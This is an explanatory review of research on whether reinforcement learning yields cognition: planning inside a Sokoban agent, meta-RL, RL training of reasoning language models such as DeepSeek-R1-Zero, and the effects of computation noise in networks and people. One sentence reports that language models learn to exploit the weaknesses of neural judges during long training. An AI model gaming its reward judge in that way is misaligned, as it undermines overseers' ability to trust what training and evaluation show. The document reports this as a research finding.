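To test the role of these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 of the route channels at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times stronger, which enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 boards. That result would be hard to predict without understanding how the network works.

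Their results also show the weakness of probes. Writing a different plan directly into the channels for box and agent moves changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1 per cent of cases. The earlier method, which used the patterns that probes had found, worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for box moves but only 20.7 per cent for agent moves. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, some of the probes' weight was on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

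The connections that extend a route encode where each move leads, so they are part of a model of the game. A model-free learning rule has therefore produced an agent that uses a model. Richens and colleagues left open whether a general agent uses the model that its policy must contain, but in this narrower agent researchers can identify the connections through which it uses the model.

The Sokoban network usually takes the shorter route because shorter routes join up first and then suppress competing routes. A textbook planner would instead calculate the total reward for each route and choose the highest. The network's activity does not record a route's length, although every step reduces the agent's reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network can still evaluate its plans well enough to reject a blocked one.

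*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) extends these findings to a smaller network, with one layer that runs once per move. This network's plans are also readable, but they cover only the near future, and it does much worse on levels that require long-term planning. Agents of both sizes sometimes pace about before they start pushing boxes. In the larger one, the plan changes faster during these pauses. Although nobody rewarded the agent for pausing, it gives up a little reward to do so and acts better later, which resembles thinking as Hanna and Corrado define it.

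### A learning procedure inside the network

The policies in these examples stayed the same once the weights were fixed, whereas meta-reinforcement learning produces a policy that can itself learn.

Suppose an agent plays two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, but which is which changes at random before each session. Over many sessions each machine pays half the time, so an agent that stores one value per machine learns nothing useful. A recurrent network that receives its last action and reward as input can adjust its choices during a session, because its activity serves as a short-term memory.

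The best way to do so follows from probability theory. At the start, the left machine is equally likely to be the good one or the bad one. After one win on the left, the probability that it is the good one is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

After a second win on the left, the probability that the left arm is the better one is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent. A loss on the left cancels a win. An agent that kept track of this probability could choose well after a pull or two, without changing any weights.

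*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes how ordinary RL can train a recurrent network whose activity carries out a second, faster RL algorithm, a result it calls deep meta-RL. The slow algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many related tasks. The fast one is a complete RL algorithm that decides when to explore and improves its choices in response to reward. Its learning rate and way of exploring can be very different from those of the slow algorithm. The main evidence is that the network still learns new tasks when researchers hold its weights constant. This is a kind of intervention that removes the slow algorithm, so any remaining learning must come from the network's activity.

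In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that the activity acts as a belief state, a summary of the agent's observations that indicates which task it is probably facing. The 80 and 94 per cent above are belief states of this kind. Their experiments support the idea, which also helps to explain why such agents fail. After five wins in a row on the left, an ideal agent for these sessions is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the left machine is the better one. If someone then secretly swaps the machines, the agent will need about eight more pulls on average to return to 50 per cent. It makes no allowance for a swap because none ever happened in training.

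An engineer could make this agent less stubborn by making its memory fade. Training should also favour forgetting if swaps are common, because a network that gives less weight to old results would then earn more reward. This suggests that some useful imperfections could arise from training in the right environment, without being copied from the brain.

Meta-RL is also a theory about the brain. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) try to explain why people grasp a new video game within minutes, while AI systems of the time needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play. They propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until it works as a learning system of its own. If they are right, reward has trained how people learn as well as their habits, which would support the strong reading of the claim that humans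 are reinforcement learners.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later experiment by Hattori and colleagues in which the rewarded option kept changing. The animals' improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between cells in part of the prefrontal cortex, while their learning within a session depended on the activity of the same area. The theory predicts this division, but the result does not show that the animals' fast learning procedure is the same as the networks'.

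### Grid cells and the designer's choices

Rats and other mammals have grid cells, which fire when the animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced points on the floor. Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reported in 2018 that units in an artificial network had developed similar patterns, and that an agent containing this network navigated well. The grid-like units came from supervised training, not from reward. The network was trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction. At every step, its output was compared with the correct activity of simulated cells that already encoded position and direction. RL trained the rest of the agent to use the result.

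Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of networks on path integration for *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Nearly all learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. These units appeared mainly when the researchers trained the networks to match the output of particular kinds of simulated cells, with particular settings. So the resemblance to the brain came more from these choices than from the navigation task.

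The Sokoban studies deserve some of the same suspicion. Guez and colleagues gave their agent a memory laid out like the board, which makes it easy to extend a route from square to square. With a memory that had no spatial layout, the agent solved only 74 per cent of levels. The design made this sort of planning much easier to learn, though it contained neither a plan nor a rule for making one. The training signal was still only reward, unlike in the grid-cell studies. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connections in four other networks of this design, so the mechanism is not a fluke of one training run.

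### Which imperfections these agents lacked

None of these agents had unreliable cells, scarce energy or a body that could die, but they were limited in size and began training with incomplete knowledge. Their designers also used randomness. To make AlphaZero's practice games more varied, for example, they chose some of its early moves partly by chance and added noise to the network's move preferences. This exploration came from a random number generator running on hardware that worked normally.

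The Sokoban network forms its plans without computation noise. Given the same board and stored activity, it produces the same plan every time. So if forming, rejecting and following such a plan is cognition, cognition does not need noise in the system's processing. Noise might still help an agent learn such a plan faster.

Whether the Sokoban agent's planning counts as cognition depends on which of the earlier tests is applied. The agent appears to act for reasons in Butlin's sense, since it chooses which way to push a box based on where the push leads. Bush and colleagues give examples of it changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. If Dung's stricter standard requires reflecting on one's reasons, the agent would fail it, and nobody has found such reflection in its activity. It also fails any test that requires a living body, regardless of what probes or interventions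 show.

The agent's world is also very small. It can see the whole warehouse, the rules never change, and every push has a predictable result. Jaeger and colleagues could accept every finding about the agent and reply that its designers had already decided what was relevant. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in an agent trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent without recurrent memory. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

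## Language models trained with rewards: what the training adds

The Sokoban agent began with random weights, so its plans could only come from reward and the design of its network. Language models that reason in writing before they answer can do far more, but it is harder to tell what reward contributed because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward.

### Two stages of training

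A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers give it a large body of text and adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability. The right answer is whatever the writer wrote next, so this is a form of supervised learning. Engineers call the result a base model.

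Human text contains a lot of reasoning, such as proofs in textbooks and forum posts where people correct their own mistakes. A model that predicts such text well may learn ways of reasoning along with facts.

The second stage is RL. The situation is the question plus everything the model has written so far, each action is writing the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The model writes a complete answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that this suits maths and code because a program can verify the answers. Engineers had already used RL to make chatbots helpful and polite, but people disagree about what counts as a helpful answer.

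Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, which change the probabilities of actions directly and do not need to store a value for each one. In one popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a score, A, that compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

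Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive score more likely and those in answers with a negative score less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from the question.

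The model would also learn nothing if it wrote the same answer 16 times. GRPO therefore needs some randomness in how the model chooses tokens, and a random number generator supplies it.

Training in two stages makes it hard to tell where an ability came from. If a model checks its arithmetic after RL, it may have learned to do so from reward, or it may have learned from human writing and then checked more often because checking earned reward. Only the first case would support the claim that reward alone can produce cognition.

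### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Engineers often train a base model on worked solutions before they start RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Their team at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The instructions told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but not how to reason. Half of the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the other half on whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. The team did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges' weaknesses during long training.

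The model trained for 10,400 steps, answering 32 questions 16 times each at every step. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent, far above the average for human competitors. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same figures as the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*.

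The model's answers also grew longer, although the reward did not favour length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. In one example, it wrote "Wait, wait" several lines into solving an equation with nested square roots, then went back to the original equation. This looks like thinking as Hanna and Corrado define it, since the intermediate steps are not rewarded themselves but can lead to a better answer.

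The engineers also contributed to this growth by doubling the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after step 8,200. Answer length and accuracy then both jumped.

Some of what the model learned does not look like simple imitation. It occasionally mixed Chinese and English in the same piece of reasoning. When the team built a more readable successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. An early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on thousands of examples of human-style reasoning, scored 59.0 per cent on AIME. RL then raised its score to 74.0 per cent.

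Guo and colleagues describe their method as pure reinforcement learning, but they applied it to a model already pretrained on a vast amount of mathematics. This base model solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems before receiving any reward. They conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks.

### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

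In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves within k attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Another model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so both of its figures are 50 per cent. The second model is much more reliable than the base model but can solve fewer of the problems.

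Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 821 maths problems that were not in its RL training set.

| RL training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
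| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With many attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses don't explain most of these successes. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school-level maths problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Base models can also correct themselves. One problem asked how many residents of a town owned all four items on a list. The base model's first calculation implied a negative number of residents, and it wrote that there must be an error. After a second failed attempt, it announced a different approach and reached the correct answer, 73. The "wait" moment in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore weak evidence that reward created self-correction.

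The researchers' explanation is that RL can only reinforce answers the model produces. An agent learning Go can start from random moves because some random games end in a win. Random tokens almost never form a proof, so the model needs its pretraining to earn any reward. But pretraining also keeps the model's answers similar to those it already gives.

They conclude that current RL methods make models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason, and often reduce the number of problems they can solve. The evidence for this reduction is less consistent than their summary suggests. When they compared six RL algorithms on the 821 problems, the models trained with three of them had a pass@256 between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points higher than the base model's. A safer conclusion is that RL added very little at 256 attempts.

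The paper contrasts RL with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation did increase the number of problems the small model could solve. However, the stronger model in its example was DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained extensively with RL, so rewards may have helped create the reasoning that the small model copied.

Pass@k also leaves the examiner to find the correct answer. A student who hands in 256 answers, only one of them correct, has not solved the problem unless she can tell which one it is. The base model needs a program to pick out its correct answers, while the RL-trained model is more likely to produce one without that help. Deciding which answer to give is part of cognition, so this is a cognitive improvement even if the base model could have written every solution.

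### From no successes to nearly all

More recent work suggests the result depends partly on how long training lasts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model answered incorrectly before RL and correctly after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, much smaller than the gain from learning to format answers correctly.

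*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of a new ability. The researchers adapted the computer game *Manufactoria*, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. One component removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot in a direction that depends on that colour. Another adds a colour to the end. A typical task is to accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have read the solutions.

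The model, which had 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With a reward only for complete solutions, GRPO had nothing to reinforce, and training failed. The researchers then tried two stages:

1. They rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its factory handled correctly. It made quick progress for about 100 steps and then stalled, still with almost no complete solutions.
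2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Then its success rate shot up to nearly 100 per cent.

It is reasonable to call the result a new ability, because the base model did not solve the puzzles in 12,800 attempts. In a sense, RL only increased the tiny chance the base model already had of writing each solution, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. But by this standard no training could teach a model anything new.

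The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practice on related puzzles helped only if they required similar strategies. One set prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but another set of about the same difficulty did not.

They also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After learning separately about features such as gravity and moving containers, it succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time at writing programs that combined two of them, up from almost never before RL. It still failed on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats exactly the same path.

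### Combining old skills

The bouncing-ball programs raise the question of whether a new combination of familiar skills should count as new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model individual functions but not how to apply one to the result of another. For example, if g doubles a number and f adds 3, the model might know both rules without having seen f(g(5)) = 13. RL helped it learn to combine functions, which it could then do in new settings.

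*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. It used problems in which each part depended on the answer to the one before. If the model had seen worked examples with two parts, RL taught it to handle problems with three to five. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part on its own. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough to learn to combine them.

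Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked more closely at what a model learns to combine. They used Countdown, a game in which the player does arithmetic with a given set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After RL, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had practised with, and could use arrangements of brackets it had not seen. It learned to solve problems that divide into two similar parts before those with many nested steps, and it still had trouble when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression. This may be because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

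People also solve many new problems by combining methods they already know. A model that learns to do this through reward has gained an ability, even if every method came from human text. But planning may be harder to improve than the individual steps. *Primitives and Paths* cites research in which RL mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions to familiar kinds of problem, while weak planning still limited them on less familiar ones.

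### Habits a model needs before it can improve

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same RL training on the game Countdown for two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

The researchers suspected that the difference came from four habits:

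- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working;
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before RL began. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by another language model, that displayed the habits, and then repeated the RL. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked equally well, as long as they displayed the habits. Solutions of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from letting Llama write more.

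All the examples came from Countdown, so Llama might have learned tricks specific to that game. The researchers therefore selected mathematical documents from the web in which the writer showed the habits, and used a language model to rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on this material, but not after pretraining on similar documents in which the habits were rare.

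This is strong evidence that the habits cause the improvement, at least in this game and at this size of model. It also suggests that the human text supplies much of what looks most like thinking. Once Llama had learned all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, which were less useful in Countdown. Qwen also changed how it checked its work. At first it wrote comments, such as that a result was too high, but later it just tried one solution after another until it found the right one.

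It may be possible to learn these habits from reward alone. The Sokoban network learned to drop a blocked route without human examples. But it had only a few possible moves and a memory laid out like the board, whereas a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at each step. With so many choices, the model seems to need some of these habits before reward training begins.

### Knowing of and knowing how

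Dale Schuurmans, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, is more pessimistic about RL in its present form. IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a talk in which he distinguished knowing of a method from knowing how to carry it out. A language model can explain Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, but it will eventually make a mistake if it has to follow the algorithm step by step on larger and larger networks.

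Part of his explanation is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but finding the best first move on a route takes more computation as the network grows. If the model must name the move immediately, it can only learn to give plausible answers. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. In an experiment with logic problems, models that learned from correctly ordered steps reached about 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers scrambled the order, accuracy fell to chance, although each step was still correct.

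RL avoids the problem of badly ordered examples because the model writes its own steps. But Schuurmans argued that policy-gradient methods tend to settle on one way of answering, which may be wrong, and can take arbitrarily long to find the best one. Engineers usually respond by making the model's choices more random. In his view, this only makes the model search more widely around the wrong answers, without moving it towards the right ones. His argument is a reason to doubt that brain-like noise would fix the problem.

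A different biological limit, small working memory, may be more useful to reproduce. A language model adds every step to a growing text, so it never has to reuse memory the way a classical algorithm does. Schuurmans speculated that learning to reuse memory might force the model to find short, general rules. Cohen and colleagues argue that a small working memory forces people to do the same.

His example does not show that language models lack cognition either, since a person following Dijkstra's algorithm by hand would also make a mistake on a large enough network. The more serious worry is that a model may be able to describe a method but not use it, even on small problems, and researchers can test for that.

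### Learning from people and learning from the world

Yue and colleagues suggest that models might discover more if they could act in an environment over many turns, and they cite a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton argue that AI has depended on human data and should now learn mainly from the results of its own actions, over long periods and with rewards that come from the world. An agent that learns only from human reasoning also inherits human mistakes. An agent that had learned from people 5,000 years ago might explain the weather by spirits, and it would need to make predictions and observe the results to discover the error.

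Sutton was more critical of language models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year. He said that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that predicting text is not a real goal because it does not aim to change anything outside the model. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it applies less well to a model learning to build *Manufactoria* factories, because tests determine whether a factory works, regardless of what a person would say about it. But that model learns only during training and in a tiny artificial world, which is far from the continual learning Sutton wants.

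Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so evolution must have given it much of what it needs. In his view, pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution that produces something more like a ghost than an animal, an imitation assembled from what people have written. Much of an animal's ability also comes from outside its own experience, which weakens the objection that a language model's abilities cannot be its own because they came from human text.

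Reward did not necessarily produce those abilities, because a language model has a great deal of human reasoning to copy, while evolution had none. This reliance on human text matters a lot for whether RL can give rise to cognition, though it may not matter for whether the finished system has cognition.

### Why a score does not reveal the source of an ability

By late 2026, the evidence suggests that RL does more than bring out what a base model can already do, but does not teach reasoning from nothing. The experiments reviewed here mostly used small or medium-sized models, so their results may not hold for the largest ones. Outsiders often cannot compare the largest models before and after RL, because companies do not release the base models or the training details.

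DeepSeek's model scored 15.6 per cent before RL and 77.9 per cent after it. The final score alone would not show how much RL contributed. Comparing the two scores shows that RL made a large difference, but not whether the model learned new methods or became more reliable at using those it already had.

Interactive tests, in which a model has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, come closer to the learning Sutton has in mind. A good score could still have several sources. The model might use what people have written about similar games, or RL on other games might have taught it how to explore. The software around the model might also keep notes and select its next input, in which case engineers supplied part of the ability.

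The most direct way to separate the effect of reward from that of human text would be to give the same rewards to a network that had not been trained on any text. Schuurmans described a result that even a transformer with random weights can in principle carry out any computation, so such a network would have the capacity to reason. But it would start by producing random tokens, which would almost never receive a reward, so GRPO would have almost nothing to reinforce.

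## Controlled experiments: adding biological limits to artificial networks

Unreliable units might have helped the Sokoban agent learn to plan sooner or cope better with strange levels. Researchers can test such possibilities directly by training two groups of networks that have the same design, training material and amount of practice, and differ only in one biological limit. If the groups then perform differently, the limit is the likely cause.

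Networks that start from different random weights end up with different scores, so researchers need to compare many networks with and without the limit, ideally in pairs that start from the same weights. A little noise may help where a lot would drown out everything the network has learned, so researchers usually try several strengths of the limit, and they should tune any rival method just as carefully. A limit can affect how the network learns, how it performs after training, or both. Removing the limit after training helps to separate these effects.

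Some of the best-known experiments trained networks on labelled answers, including the next word of a text, rather than on rewards. Their results are therefore about neural networks in general and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

### Noisy networks and unfamiliar combinations

Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained their networks entirely with reward. Each network had 48 recurrent units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. At every step, the network combines its previous activity with what it now observes to give each unit an input, and the unit responds with

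activity = tanh(input + noise)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The noise is a new random number for each unit at each step, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. This is computation noise, since the network observes everything clearly and the randomness enters only in the processing. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures the noise's typical size and is 0 in an exact network.

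The networks first learned the meanings of eight symbols. On each trial, a network saw one symbol five times in a row, chose one of two actions, and received a reward of 1 or −1. Four symbols favoured one action and four favoured the other, with reliabilities from 60 to 90 per cent. The researchers trained 50 networks at each noise level with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and then froze the weights. Both the exact and the noisy networks came close to the best possible performance on this task.

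In the test, each trial showed several different symbols, which had never happened in training. Suppose the first symbol favours left with 80 per cent reliability, and the next two favour right with 70 per cent each. The first makes left 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely as right. Each of the others makes right 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely as left, so together they make it 2.33² ≈ 5.44 times as likely. Right is therefore the better choice, and is correct with a probability of 5.44 / (5.44 + 4), or about 58 per cent.

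The exact networks used only the first symbol, so they would have chosen left. If symbols of each reliability are equally common, this gives the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, however many symbols follow. Networks with a noise level of 1 scored 87.3 per cent, and a perfect calculation would have scored 91.9. The noisy networks used every symbol, giving more weight to the more reliable ones and somewhat more to the early ones. The main pattern in their activity closely followed the probability that Bayes' rule gives after each symbol, although no reward had ever depended on combining different symbols.

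The repetition in training probably explains much of this. An exact network can store the symbol perfectly the first time it appears, so it gains nothing from the other four appearances. In a noisy network the stored information deteriorates, and averaging five equally noisy readings cuts the typical error by more than half. Reward therefore favours weights that keep adding up the evidence, and the same weights combine the symbols when they later differ.

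Findling and Wyart also tried other methods on networks without computation noise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most informative comparison because engineers use it routinely. Networks with 80 per cent dropout scored 84.7 per cent. Dropout closed a little over half of the gap between the 75 per cent that the first symbol provides and the perfect score, while computation noise closed almost three-quarters. Noise in the observations helped less. Penalising large weights did not help, and neither did rewarding varied choices, so making a network act more randomly was no substitute for noise in its processing.

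The difference between noise and dropout may be smaller than it appears. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, and doing so raised accuracy in this test. The 84.7 per cent probably comes from networks that still had dropout on, in which case it understates the accuracy that networks trained with dropout can reach.

### When the better lever changes

An agent that has never seen two slot machines swap payout rates is slow to notice when they do, as the meta-RL example showed. Findling and Wyart's second experiment tested networks in this situation. The networks played games with two levers, one that paid out 95 per cent of the time and one that paid out 5 per cent. In training, the better lever stayed the same throughout each game. In the test, each game lasted 50 pulls and the payout rates swapped halfway through.

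The exact networks had trouble switching away from the lever they had come to prefer. Networks with a noise level of about 0.5 switched to the other lever much sooner, but stronger noise made performance worse again.

In longer games, where the levers swapped every 25 pulls, the noisy networks again did better. They also behaved as if they had a higher learning rate than in games without swaps. People adjust their learning in the same way, and earlier models of this ability either had an extra mechanism for it or were trained with changing rewards.

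Practice works well as a substitute for noise. When Findling and Wyart trained networks on the games with swaps, the exact networks did almost as well as the noisy ones, and both kinds adjusted their learning rates. The paper also cites noise-free systems that adapt in this way, some because their memory leaks and others because their units control how much of the past to keep. Noise also prepared networks for a change they had never practised. That could be valuable to an animal, which cannot practise for everything that might happen to it. Networks that practised with uncertainty, on mixed sequences, learned the symbols more slowly than networks that practised one symbol at a time.

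Findling and Wyart criticise dropout because its best rate was 80 per cent in the symbol experiment but 50 per cent in the lever experiment. But they also used twice as much computation noise for the symbols as for the levers, so an engineer would have had to tune either method.

### Whether the finished network needs its noise

To test whether computation noise helps only by shaping the weights during training, Findling and Wyart switched it off in networks that had trained with it. Accuracy on the symbol sequences fell sharply, and the networks took longer to change levers. By contrast, accuracy on the symbol task rose when they switched off dropout or noise in the observations. They concluded that computation noise also helps a trained network, for instance by pushing it out of a settled state when the evidence changes. Of the study's results, this one best supports the idea that a thinking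 system should be noisy while it thinks.

Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that removing noise can harm a network simply because the network was trained with it. They trained recurrent networks to compute simple functions such as a sine curve and to steer a particle through a maze, using correct outputs rather than rewards as the training signal. Networks that received noise before the activation function, the step that turns a unit's input into its response, made the smallest errors at about the noise level they had trained with, and did worse with either less or more. In the function task, the researchers also trained networks with noise after this step, and these did best with no noise.

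The reason is that noise can change a unit's average response. Most of these networks used roughly the same rule, which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a unit's input is 0 and the noise adds either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The response is then 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.5. Without noise, the response is always 0. Training has adjusted the rest of the network to an average of 0.5, so the network is miscalibrated when the noise is removed. In the maze, the particle then consistently stopped short of its destination. Eckstein and Srinivasan regard this as a form of overfitting, in which the network has adapted too closely to the noise it trained with.

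Findling and Wyart also added their noise before the activation function, so the same thing could have happened in their networks. They used tanh, which flattens out at both ends. With an input of 1, a unit's response is 0.76 without noise but averages only about 0.55 with a noise level of 1, because noise that lowers the input changes the response more than noise that raises it. Removing the noise therefore makes active units respond more strongly than they did in training. A unit near its ceiling also changes less when new evidence arrives, which might be why the networks made poorer use of later symbols. The comparison with removing dropout is not a fair one, because Findling and Wyart rescaled the activity to keep its average the same when they removed dropout, but they describe no such correction for computation noise.

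However, poor calibration may not be the whole explanation. Removing the noise improved performance in the networks trained on games with swaps, even though it must have changed their units' average responses too. Eckstein and Srinivasan's result would suggest that performance should get worse. Perhaps errors that would spoil a sine curve matter less in a choice between two levers, since the network only has to favour the correct one. The networks in the two studies also differed in their activation functions and in how they learned.

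An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by replacing each unit's noisy response with its average. A unit with an input of 1 would then always respond with 0.55. If accuracy recovered, the finished network would need the flatter response curve but not the randomness. If accuracy stayed low, Findling and Wyart's interpretation would be much stronger.

### Noise in human learning

People's decisions are noisy even when they can see their options clearly. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people chose between two gambles of similar value and later faced the same choice again. They reversed their preference about a quarter of the time. Slips of the finger cannot explain this, because people are inconsistent only about 2 to 5 per cent of the time when one gamble is plainly better than the other.

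Sanborn and colleagues distinguish noise in the senses, in the response, and in the computations between them. Researchers measured the third kind with a task much like the one with the eight symbols, giving people exactly the same sequences more than once. Mistakes should repeat if a person has a faulty rule and vary if their processing is noisy. Computation noise accounted for most of the shortfall from ideal performance, and about two-thirds of this shortfall was random.

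Findling, Wyart and others looked for similar noise in learning from reward in 2019. They added a random term, ε (epsilon), to the usual rule for updating the value of an action:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + ε

The typical size of ε is ζ|r − Q|, so bigger surprises produce noisier updates. If ζ (zeta) is 0.25 and a person expects 50 points but gets 60, the typical random error in her update is 2.5 points. If she gets 90, it is 10 points. In this model, a person can choose the worse option without intending to explore, because a random error has made its value look higher. The researchers concluded that most choices of the apparently worse option came from noise in learning.

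The noisy networks developed the same pattern. The noise in each unit always had the same typical size, but the combined effect of the noise on the network's decision grew with the size of the update. This did not happen when the researchers added noise to networks that had trained without it, so training with noise must have arranged the weights to produce the pattern. The amounts of noise were also similar, with a typical best-fitting ζ of 0.20 for the networks, 0.25 for 29 people in the laboratory and 0.37 for 198 people online. Some of the human noise may not be random, since the researchers had earlier estimated that about 30 per cent of it came from consistent biases.

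Findling and Wyart also compared noise with performance among the 198 people tested online, in a game where the payoffs of two options drifted over time. People with moderate noise earned more than those with the least noise. A simulated learner with the same kind of noise did worse as its noise increased, so this simple model does not predict the human result. But the researchers did not change anyone's noise level, so the people with the lowest estimates may have differed in some other way, for example by being less attentive or by sticking with one option regardless of its payoff.

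Other evidence complicates the idea that people benefit from noise in learning when the world changes. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports that, in a volatile condition, people's choices became more variable but their learning became less noisy. If people coped with change mainly through noise in learning, their learning should have been noisier in that condition. People seem to have some control over how noisy they are, which is hard to explain if the noise is only a fault in nerve cells.

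Sanborn and colleagues give noise a different role. They propose that the brain cannot weigh every hypothesis at once, so it considers a few by moving at random from one to another nearby, with an occasional larger jump. Human judgements fit this idea, because successive errors resemble each other and very large errors are more common than a bell curve would predict. Findling and Wyart's noise has neither feature when it enters the network, so it does not closely match human noise, although some of its effects are similar.

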